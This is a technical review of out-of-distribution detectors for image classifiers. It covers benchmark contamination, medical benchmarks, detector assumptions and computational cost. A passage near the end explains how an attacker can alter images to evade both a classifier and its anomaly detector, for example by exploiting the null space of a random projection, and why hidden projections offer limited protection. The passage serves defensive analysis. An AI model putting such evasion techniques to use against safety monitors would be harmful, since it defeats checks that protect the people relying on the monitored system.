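Some published detectors do better than this ideal, which is a bad sign. With a contrastively trained ResNet-50, the Nyström detector of Fang and colleagues had an AUROC of 92.3% on Places and accepted 29.8% of the images. If 59.5% of the Places images show known objects, the detector must have rejected at least half of those. By the same reasoning, CoRP, which accepted 9.0% of the textures on the standard ResNet-50, must have rejected about two thirds of the textures that show known objects. The network may have overlooked the objects, or the detector may have responded to the kind of picture, such as a landscape or a close-up. The benchmark counts these rejections as successes either way. The calculation assumes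 that both papers used the same images, and the audited share for Places, estimated from a sample of 400, could be off by about five points.

Contamination can also penalise the better classifier. One photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a false acceptance. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct OOD detection. Removing all images with known objects lowered the FPR95 of a vision transformer on Places by 19.6 percentage points with softmax confidence and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance.

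### NINCO

*In or Out?* also introduced a clean OOD set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves and dropped the ambiguous ones. They calculate FPR95 for each class and average over the classes. With about 92 images per class, the rate for a single class has a standard error of up to about five percentage points.

The rankings of both detectors and classifiers changed on NINCO. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM had the lowest FPR95 on the older OOD sets, but the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest on NINCO. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, rose from sixth place to second. With softmax confidence as the score, transformers pretrained with CLIP did best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional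 network, beat them on NINCO.

Even the best combination, the pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, had very uneven results across classes. Its mean FPR95 was 27.5%, but it wrongly accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier labelled as bagels.

NINCO comes with a separate collection of simple synthetic images that any detector ought to reject. The collection is divided into tests, and a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every completely black, white or grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, so a detector that does well on photographs may still miss this fault.

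*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, which has 31,807 images from 637 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 averages results on NINCO with results on the contaminated SSB-hard, so the ideal detector from the table would reach only 89.6% on its near-OOD test.

### Tuning, image format and backbone

Many detectors have settings, such as the number of principal directions or the kernel width. Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers chose these settings using test images, which makes the results too optimistic. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside OOD images for this purpose, from classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets. But these images come from TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O, which also supply test images, so tuning can still adapt a detector to the style of a test set.

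The same problem affects training with outliers. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, about seven points above the best detectors applied to an already trained classifier. Its outliers came from ImageNet classes and resembled TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. Outlier exposure reached 81.4% on far-OOD images, lower than several methods that used no outliers.

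A user without OOD images also has to choose the detector itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* proposes predicting a shortlist of suitable detectors from how tightly the training features cluster by class. The predictor learned from VGG-13 networks and produced shortlists for ResNet-18 networks. With these shortlists, the gap to the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than with the best fixed choice. However, this comparison scores a shortlist by its best member, and the user would not know which member that is.

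Detectors can recognise OOD images by their format instead of their content. Zhang and colleagues excluded the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because obvious artefacts made detection trivial. Zhou tested feature autoencoders on such resized sets, so their high scores may partly reflect the resizing. Compression could have a similar effect if the ID and OOD images are stored in different file formats. NINCO's synthetic images avoid this because they match the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet images.

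The classifier's input size also affects the results. On NINCO, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had a mean FPR95 of 31.9% with 224-pixel inputs and 27.5% with 384-pixel inputs. Fang and colleagues used 224 pixels for ResNet-50 and 384 for ViT-B/16, so their comparison of the two backbones varies input size as well as architecture.

Backbone choice had a much larger effect than input size. The next table gives the mean FPR95 (%) on NINCO from *In or Out?*.

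| Classifier | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | ViM | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 62.7 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1K only | 69.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 49.6 | 41.5 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 72.4 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 77.9 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four scores on the first two classifiers and the worst on ResNet-50. ImageNet-21K contains some of NINCO's classes, so pretraining had included some of the supposedly unknown objects. A separate check found no clear difference in the benefit of pretraining between classes with and without this overlap.

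Training details affect detection results even when the architecture is fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested ASH, a detector that removes and rescales some of the classifier's activations before computing a score. They found that training ResNet-50 with AugMix, which randomly alters and mixes training images, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that a separate study by Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models, each with a different training recipe, and that no detector was best for all of them.

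### Comparisons on the same classifier

Because the backbone matters so much, detectors should be compared on the same trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues did this for several feature-based scores, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The entries are near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
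| Softmax confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

On both ImageNet datasets, ViM and the nearest-neighbour distance detected far-OOD images better than softmax confidence did, but near-OOD images worse. Hyperdimensional Feature Fusion showed the same pattern on CIFAR. A benchmark made up mostly of far-OOD sets therefore favours these methods over softmax confidence.

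Results also vary between training runs. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Dense Connectivity Benefit Outlier Detection?*, trained ten network architectures with five random seeds each, using CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. AUROC varied much more between seeds than classification accuracy did. Each training run lasted only 20 epochs, so fully trained networks may vary less. Fu and colleagues claim improvements of 0.8 points for their own method on this task and 1.1 points with the datasets swapped.

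Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 100 epochs and repeated each run three times. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.20 points for the nearest-neighbour distance, 0.28 for ViM and 2.40 for the Mahalanobis distance. A one-point improvement over the nearest-neighbour distance or ViM is probably real if it appears in several runs, but a single run is weak evidence of a one-point improvement over the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet-200, the standard deviations for these three scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 points.

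The benchmark uses one training run per classifier for ImageNet-1K, so it gives no standard deviations. If results vary between runs about as much as they do on ImageNet-200, seeds alone would not explain the 1.5-point lead of dynamic covariance calibration over ViM. But that lead is an average over four networks, and most of it came from ResNet-50, so the choice of networks is a greater concern.

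Results from different papers are harder to compare. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, ViM's average AUROC is 85.8% over four OOD sets in the paper by Fang and colleagues, 83.9% over six in the dynamic covariance experiments, and 83.6% over five in the ClaFR experiments. In OpenOOD v1.5 it is 72.1% on near-OOD sets and 92.7% on far-OOD sets. These differences are larger than most claimed improvements.

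Fang and colleagues compared linear and kernel subspaces on one ResNet-50 but did not include a random linear projection. Wilson and colleagues tested random projections on a different network and dataset but did not test a PCA or kernel detector. These results therefore cannot show whether a random linear projection of ResNet-50 features would do better or worse than a kernel subspace.

A fair comparison of detectors requires comparable network training as well as identical OOD sets. With a ResNet-50, RecOE averaged 91.1% on the four common ImageNet sets and the Nyström detector averaged 91.0%. RecOE retrained the network with outlier images, while the Nyström detector used the standard network.

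### Medical benchmarks

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets across three medical tasks. Many of the distribution shifts could occur in a hospital.

- **MIDOG:** the classifier recognises dividing cells in images of tissue. The covariate-shifted images come from other scanners, and the near-OOD images mostly show other types of cancer, some of them in dogs.
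- **PhaKIR:** the classifier recognises surgical instruments in video of gallbladder operations. The covariate-shifted images contain smoke, and the near-OOD images show other instruments or operations.
- **OASIS-3:** the classifier distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients in brain scans. The covariate-shifted scans come from another scanner or use another magnetic resonance setting. The near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or use computed tomography.

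The entries below are AUROC in percent for covariate-shifted, near-OOD and far-OOD images, in that order. In this benchmark the detector should flag all three groups.

| Score | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 53.4 / 55.9 / 80.9 | 32.0 / 50.2 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 53.5 / 78.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.0 / 61.6 / 90.2 | 34.1 / 55.4 / 37.8 | 98.8 / 97.7 / 100 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 58.6 / 63.2 / 90.9 | 56.0 / 76.5 / 51.5 | 96.3 / 96.2 / 100 |
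| PCA residual | 60.3 / 65.8 / 92.4 | 57.1 / 77.0 / 57.3 | 97.0 / 96.7 / 100 |
| ViM | 59.7 / 62.7 / 84.8 | 72.4 / 81.1 / 55.3 | 98.8 / 98.4 / 100 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 99.2 / 91.8 / 100 | 65.1 / 97.1 / 98.5 | 100 / 99.5 / 100 |

Feature-based scores did much better than softmax confidence here, the reverse of the near-OOD result on ImageNet, partly because the instrument classifier was often more confident on OOD images. When it predicted "grasper", its mean confidence was 79% on ID images and 94% on images from robotic kidney surgery. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may produce more compact feature clouds, but they leave the explanation to further research. ASH averaged only 57.6% AUROC on the medical near-OOD images, although it had the highest AUROC on ImageNet-1K among the detectors tested on the standard ResNet-50 in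 OpenOOD v1.5.

The PCA residual and ViM are still far from reliable. On average across the three tasks, each accepted about half of the near-OOD images at the usual threshold. On PhaKIR, both did worse on far-OOD images, such as eye operations, than on near-OOD ones.

The detector in the last row combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its high scores may be misleading. It did well when the scanner or hospital changed along with the cell type, but much worse on one MIDOG set in which only the cell type differed, so it probably responds mainly to changes in image appearance, which early layers record. It also uses ID and OOD validation images to learn the layer weights, and the OOD ones come from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. In OpenOOD v1.5, where the validation images come from other classes, the same method had a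 near-OOD AUROC of 49.7% on ImageNet-1K, no better than chance.

The backbone matters in medicine too. Di Salvo and colleagues reported an AUROC of 92.1% for the PCA residual on MIDOG's new scanners, compared with 60.3% here. They used frozen features from a vision transformer, while Gutbrod and colleagues trained the whole network to classify cells. That training may have removed scanner information from the last layer, which would help the classifier but make a change of scanner harder to detect.

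In driving, the road-scene benchmarks described in the previous section score individual pixels, so their results cannot be compared with these whole-image figures.

### Should a detector flag covariate-shifted images?

Gutbrod and colleagues want the detector to flag covariate-shifted images, while Zhang and colleagues want it to accept them. The "full-spectrum" test of OpenOOD v1.5 therefore counts these images as ID, which lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1K by more than ten points. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

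The full-spectrum figure is a weighted average of the AUROC against ordinary ID images and the AUROC against shifted ones. The test contains 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones, so the AUROC against shifted images alone must be about 47%. Softmax confidence therefore distinguishes shifted images of known objects from near-OOD images about as well as chance.

The case for accepting shifted images is that their classes have not changed. A person asked to sort dogs from cars would not call a blurred photo of a dog an unknown object. A monitor that rejects the photo also discards an answer that may be correct and wastes any effort to make the classifier robust to blur.

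Gutbrod and colleagues reply that hospitals often cannot make a classifier robust because they have too little training data or because privacy rules limit their access to it. Detecting the shift may then be more useful than trying to improve the classifier. They also argue for measuring detection and robustness separately, because a combined score does not show which of the two has failed.

The accuracy figures from OpenOOD v1.5 give this reply some support. The ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 54.4% of the ordinary and shifted images together. This implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images alone, so if a monitor accepted all of them, most of the resulting classifications would be wrong. But the average covers very different shifts, so the classifier may work well on some of them.

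Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its images and labels fall where the training distribution has almost no probability. Taken literally, this definition would include heavily corrupted images of known classes, which their benchmark treats as ID.

In practice, Gutbrod and colleagues use a less strict rule than their argument suggests. They count a dataset as near-OOD, even if its classes are unchanged, when the shift is large enough to make the classifier unreliable, as with computed tomography scans of the OASIS-3 patients. This suggests judging each shift by how accurate the classifier remains under it. Benchmarks can measure that accuracy because shifted images have known labels. Woodland and colleagues used a similar rule when they defined OOD scans by a liver model's failures.

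Feature-based scores would probably do worse on a benchmark built on that rule, because it would test whether the detector can predict the classifier's errors. Shin and Kim found that plain confidence predicts those errors better, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports a similar result for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. It also cites a medical benchmark in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure.

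## Where the assumptions about images and features fail

Results differ so much between benchmarks partly because every detector relies on assumptions about images and features that hold for some datasets and backbones but not for others.

### OOD images have unfamiliar features

Feature-based detectors assume that OOD images have features outside the region that ID features occupy. If an OOD image has the same feature vector as an ID image, both get the same score, whichever projection, distance or kernel the detector uses.

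Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). The features of dog images overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

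Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong quantity. Feature-based scores measure distance from the training features, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is between known classes. Neither is the probability that an image comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability ranks images in the same order as the ratio

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})},$$

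which depends on where the OOD images lie as well as on the ID data.

Their simplest example has one feature, with a mean of 0 for ID images, a mean of 2 for OOD images, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Scoring images by their distance from the true ID mean gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Setting the detector's ID mean far below the true one ranks images by the feature's value and raises the AUROC to 92.1%. The false mean improves detection, but choosing it requires knowing whether OOD images have higher or lower feature values than ID images.

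Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features from four ImageNet networks. Even with these labels, it could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. They also ran PCA on ID and OOD features together and chose the number of components that maximized the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance, which raised it by more than 10 points on average. However, the components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made textures and iNaturalist images harder to detect, so a designer with only ID data cannot know which components to keep.

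Larger backbones reduce the overlap slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

Some feature-based detectors can succeed where a linear classifier fails, contrary to what Li and colleagues claim. In the earlier example, where ID features lie on a circle, a kernel detector can detect an anomaly at the centre that a linear classifier would miss. Some of their OOD images may also show known objects. They report that all the logit-based methods performed close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but *In or Out?* found ImageNet objects, such as a zebra, in some of them.

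The most important reply to Li and colleagues is that their proposed alternative has the same difficulty. They want detectors to estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution, which requires examples of OOD images or assumptions about them. They tested a classifier with an extra "unknown" class, using keyboards and porcupines as known objects and cups and skyscrapers as unknown ones. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Their argument therefore shows that no detector can cover every OOD image, but a detector can still be useful against particular hazards that its designer can name and test.

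A classifier may also discard the features that would show that an image comes from a different domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, studied classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides. Features that distinguish tissue slides from street photographs do not help such a classifier separate types of tissue. Their theorem assumes that these domain features $x_d$ are independent of the features that determine the class, and that training finds the most compressed representation $z$ that still determines the class. The mutual information $I(x_d;z)$ is then zero, so $z$ contains no information about the domain.

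Real networks do not compress this fully, so Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on eleven datasets, including satellite images, food and tissue slides. They held out a third of the classes from each dataset as near-OOD data and used digits, house numbers, photographs and chest X-rays as images from other domains. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent for ten of the datasets, with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 as the classifier. Their discussion of false alarms suggests they treat OOD images as positive. If so, the figures are the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

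| Detector | Held-out classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbour on frozen DINOv2 features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The last row shows the proposed repair. A frozen DINOv2 network first flags images that lie too far from the training images, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. An ordinary detector on the fine-tuned features then checks the images that pass. This nearly eliminates the problem with other domains, but it requires a second backbone. It does not help with the held-out classes, because they belong to the same domain as the training images.

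The results also show that some domain information remained. For the colon tissue classifier, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 96.1% on textures, while the Mahalanobis distance had 13.2% with the same network. Part of the failure therefore came from scores that used the remaining information poorly.

The filter also depends on a clean reference set. On the eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, the filtered nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 52.5% on other domains. A few unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, had pushed the filter's threshold too high. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced the FPR95 to 27.9%.

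*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that a backbone trained without labels still discards information irrelevant to its training objective, and that for some choice of classes the detector needs exactly that information. Failure is guaranteed only when every non-ID image counts as OOD, so a particular benchmark can easily fail to reveal the weakness. Untrained networks have no objective that would make them discard features selectively, but Choi and Chung found that a linear layer could extract little of the class information in random features.

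### Directions with little ID variation are stable

The feature residual and the Mahalanobis distance treat even a small deviation as suspicious if ID images hardly vary in that direction. This works only if future harmless images also vary little in that direction. A reference set from one camera or one hospital cannot show whether they will.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the ID features had standard deviations of 3, 1 and 0.1. Suppose the features are normally distributed and a new camera adds 0.3 to the third feature of every image. If the classifier does not use this feature, its answers stay the same and the shift is harmless. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of the original images, the residual from the first two axes flags 85% of the new camera's images, and the Mahalanobis distance flags 71%. If the camera instead added 0.3 to the first feature, both methods would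 still flag only about 5%.

Changes of equipment affect such detectors in practice. Di Salvo and colleagues' whitened residual, for example, was good at recognising images from new scanners. Flagging those images was not necessarily useful, because the classifier may still have labelled them correctly.

Li and colleagues argue that designers should often make a classifier work across hospitals and cameras instead of having it flag images from new ones. Convolutional networks, for instance, are designed so that moving an object within an image has little effect on the output. Some methods for improving detection can make this goal harder to achieve. When Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%.

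One fix is to include images from several cameras in the reference set. If half of them come from the new camera in the example, the third feature has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Harmless images from both cameras now look normal, but so does an anomaly at 0.5, which is now 1.9 standard deviations from the mean instead of 5. If the camera that took each image is known, the system can store a separate mean for each camera, which avoids the false alarms without losing sensitivity. However, the monitor then needs reference images from each new camera before it can use that camera.

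### Anomalies are equally visible whatever they look like

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that small artefacts are often easier to detect when their colour is similar to that of the classifier's region of interest, the part of the image that matters for its task. This contradicts the natural assumption that an object is easier to detect the less it resembles the training images. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which many people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

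In the main experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions, using images without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors on images with ink or charts. They measured how far each artefact's average colour was from that of the lesions, and classed red ink as similar and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar. The full study covered 3,795 detector settings, seven benchmarks and three network architectures, with 25 training runs for the main results.

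With a ResNet-18, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Across the ink and chart benchmarks, feature-based detectors lost an average of 7.1 points on dissimilar artefacts, while detectors based on the classifier's output or last layer lost 1.5 points. The next table gives the AUROC in percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

| Detector | Ink, similar | Ink, dissimilar | Chart, similar | Chart, dissimilar |
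|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 82.2 | 70.3 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 79.5 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Feature residual | 80.7 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| CoRP | 77.5 | 70.1 | 89.4 | 85.5 |
| ViM | 70.7 | 70.1 | 59.9 | 60.7 |
| Softmax confidence | 69.2 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 58.6 |

The top four detectors lost 7 to 12 points on dissimilar ink but still did slightly better there than softmax confidence. The gap was larger on a VGG16, where the Mahalanobis distance's score fell from 80.0% to 52.4%. The charts produced much smaller gaps on the transformer.

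Images with red ink might differ from the others in more than colour. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts without changing their texture, and most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. A test on chest X-rays provides stronger evidence that the region of interest matters. The classifiers had to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright. Small bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.3%.

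The size of the effect on real artefacts is less certain. Only 22 images in the main ink test had red ink alone, which gives an AUROC near 80% a standard error of roughly five or six points. The reported confidence intervals cover variation between training runs, not this uncertainty. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best setting separately for each type of artefact, which can inflate the result for such a small group. With some layers of the ResNet-18, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black ink.

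The evidence from industrial images is even weaker. The test on metal nuts had eight images with blue ink and eight with black. The two inks were almost equally far from the nuts in colour, with distances of 40.9 and 45.1, but they fell on opposite sides of the similarity threshold of 42. The nearest-neighbour AUROC was 71.0% for blue and 36.9% for black, and it is hard to attribute that large a gap to such a small difference in colour distance.

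Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes move features along directions in which ID images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, so it can miss a large change in colour. They measured how well each principal component separated similar from dissimilar ink. In one layer of the ResNet-18, this separation had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the component's variance, which supports their suggestion but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

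Their repair removes a "nuisance subspace". It takes the five components that best separate similar from dissimilar artefacts, places them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaces each feature vector $z$ by

$$z_\perp=(I-UU^\top)z.$$

The researchers chose the components on the colour charts and tested the result on ink. The gap narrowed for several but not all of the feature-based detectors, and the projection added almost no running time. The projection cannot increase any image's Mahalanobis distance, so it must help by removing variation that hides other differences. It requires labelled examples of artefacts in different colours, which a designer with only ID images does not have.

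Randomly changing colours during training was less reliable. A light version raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC on dissimilar ink from 70.1% to 77.3%, but lowered the AUROC of DICE, a logit-based detector, on red ink by 7.2 points. A stronger version also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points. Anthony and colleagues report only one method as unaffected on the skin images, a diffusion model, which is a generative network that redraws the image and uses the pixel error as the score. It needs more computation, but here it avoids a weakness of compact features.

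### The same part appears in the same place

PaDiM and PRISM-V need aligned images because they describe each location by its own mean and covariance matrix.

Suppose that a feature averages 1 on metal and 0 on the background, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. At a location that always shows metal, a defect with a value of 0.5 is 10 standard deviations from the mean. If the objects lie at random angles and the location shows metal in only half of the images, the mean there is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the same defect lies at the mean and looks normal.

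Misalignment can also cause false alarms. If only one reference image in a hundred shows metal at that location, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.11. A flawless object that covers the location is then about 9 standard deviations from the mean. Alignment matters less for uniform textures such as leather, because every location has roughly the same distribution.

Misalignment may explain PRISM-V's poor results on screws, capsules and one type of macaroni, since loose objects can lie at different angles or positions. The results by category in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* do not establish this, because small defects, large differences between normal items, or random filters that respond poorly to the relevant details could also lower the scores.

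Averaging covariance matrices over 3 × 3 neighbouring locations helps, but this does not settle the question either, because averaging both makes the statistics more tolerant of small movements and provides more data for each estimate. The window extends only one grid cell, or two input pixels, in each direction, and the means remain separate for each location, so averaging cannot compensate for a screw that has turned by 90 degrees.

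A direct test would rotate the screws to a common angle, refit the statistics and measure the AUROC again. If the score rose sharply, misalignment would be the main cause. Another test would keep the random features but compare each patch with patches from any position in the normal training images, as PatchCore does with pretrained features.

Rotating objects into a standard position is the simplest fix for differences in orientation when the system can find the objects' outlines reliably. Adding rotated copies to the reference set would not work as well for PaDiM or PRISM-V, because it would mix metal and background at more locations. Detectors that ignore location avoid the problem but can miss misplaced parts.

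### One geometry suits all backbones

Each detector also assumes a particular arrangement of the features, such as one elliptical cloud per class or a flat subspace. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* examined whether the best detector depends on this arrangement. It compared convolutional networks and vision transformers under three training methods, which differed in their loss functions and in how the network learned to estimate its confidence.

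The study describes the arrangement in terms of neural collapse. As training continues, the features of each class tend to cluster around their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart, and the classifier's weight vectors align with them. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two of these means approaches $-1/(K-1)$, so three class means would point 120 degrees apart. Neural collapse differs from Yang and colleagues' domain feature collapse, which concerns lost information.

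The researchers summarised each network by eight measures of neural collapse, one of which compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between class means. They tested whether networks with similar measurements also had similar detector rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the training methods, and all were statistically significant.

Scores that compare features with class means or decision boundaries did better when the features collapsed more strongly. Scores based on gradients or on the wider shape of the feature distribution did better when the collapse was weaker. On the convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between classes did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the feature residual and similar scores were mostly among the best.

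The study also tested PCA as a filter. It replaces each feature vector by

$$\hat z=\mu+PP^\top(z-\mu),$$

where the columns of $P$ are the leading principal directions, and then computes an ordinary score from $\hat z$. The filter discards exactly the part of the vector that a residual detector would measure. If both used the same subspace, every filtered image would have a residual of zero.

A single filter for all classes improved many scores on convolutional networks. On fine-tuned vision transformers, giving each class its own subspace and using the one for the predicted class worked better. The low-variance directions can therefore contain useful evidence for one detector and noise for another.

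These correlations do not show that changing the geometry would change the ranking. However, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* cites an experiment in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of neural collapse during training. Stronger collapse improved OOD detection but worsened generalisation to OOD data. The paper's main benchmark used only ID datasets no larger than TinyImageNet. It ranked scores by how well they separated reliable from unreliable predictions, so its rankings are not directly comparable with AUROC-based rankings.

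Whether the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance helps OOD detection depends on the backbone. Li and colleagues gradually replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, using ResNet-50 features from ImageNet. The statistical fit to the ID data worsened at each step, but OOD detection improved. A similar change made detection much worse with the random features of PRISM-V.

A designer therefore can't choose a distance only by how well it describes the ID features. A designer without OOD images can hold out some known classes, as Yang and colleagues did, and test which score detects them best. This requires training another classifier without those classes, and its features may have a different geometry from the final classifier's.

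### Nobody chooses the image to fool the detector

An attacker can change an image so that the classifier mislabels it and the detector does not flag it. A projection to fewer dimensions helps the attacker because moving a feature vector in some directions leaves the projected vector unchanged. A matrix $R$ that reduces 2,048 features to 512 has at least 1,536 independent directions $v$ of this kind, with $Rv=0$. For example, if $R$ adds two features together, raising the first by 5 and lowering the second by 5 leaves the sum unchanged.

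An accidental deviation is unlikely to lie entirely in the directions that a random matrix maps to zero, but an attacker who knows the matrix can construct one that does. The PCA residual, by contrast, is unaffected by any movement within the principal subspace.

The attacker can change the features only by changing pixels, but this leaves a lot of freedom because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values and the feature vector has only 2,048. With access to the backbone and the detector, the attacker can use gradients to find small pixel changes that lower the anomaly score and keep the wrong answer.

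Random subspace analysis is a defence that projects a network's activations into many random subspaces instead of one and compares the results. An unaltered image should resemble its predicted class consistently across the subspaces, but an altered image may resemble it in only some. The defender can set the detection threshold using only unaltered images, so the method doesn't need examples of a particular attack.

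With more projections, there are fewer directions in which the features can change without affecting any of them. Four independent random matrices with 512 rows each have 2,048 rows in total, and almost certainly every change to the 2,048 features alters at least one of the four projections. But the detector then stores as many numbers as the original vector contains, so it loses the benefit of compression. If it joins the four projections and computes an exact Mahalanobis distance, it gets the same score as it would without any projection, by the invariance shown earlier.

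Keeping the projections secret, or drawing new ones for every image, offers only limited protection. Random projections preserve squared distances on average, so an attacker can ignore them and work in the full feature space, changing the pixels until the image's feature vector is close to that of a normal image from the target class. The two vectors are then also close in almost every random subspace. If the attacker makes the vectors identical, no analysis of those features can distinguish the images.

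Random subspaces are therefore most useful against attacks tailored to one known projection, or attacks that fool the classifier without imitating normal features. Tests of the defence should include an attacker who knows the method and minimises the average score over many random projections. A defence that works against attackers who ignore the detector may still fail against this one.

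## The cost, threshold and role of a detector in a safety-critical system

A detector whose assumptions hold must still run on the same hardware as the model it monitors, often within a few milliseconds per image.

### Memory and computation

The table lists the resources four detectors need for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 penultimate features and ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. The figures are for 32-bit numbers and exclude the backbone. The precision matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix.

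| Detector | What it stores | Memory | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | All reference vectors | 10.5 GB | 2.6 billion |
| Nearest neighbour after random projection to 512 dimensions | Projected vectors and the random matrix | 2.6 GB | 0.66 billion |
| Mahalanobis distance from one mean | Precision matrix and mean | 16.8 MB | 4.2 million |
| PCA residual | 512 principal directions and mean | 4.2 MB | 1.0 million |

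ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion multiplications. The PCA residual adds about 0.03% to that, and the nearest-neighbour search adds about 65%. The search also has to read all the reference vectors from memory, which takes 0.4 seconds at 25 GB a second.

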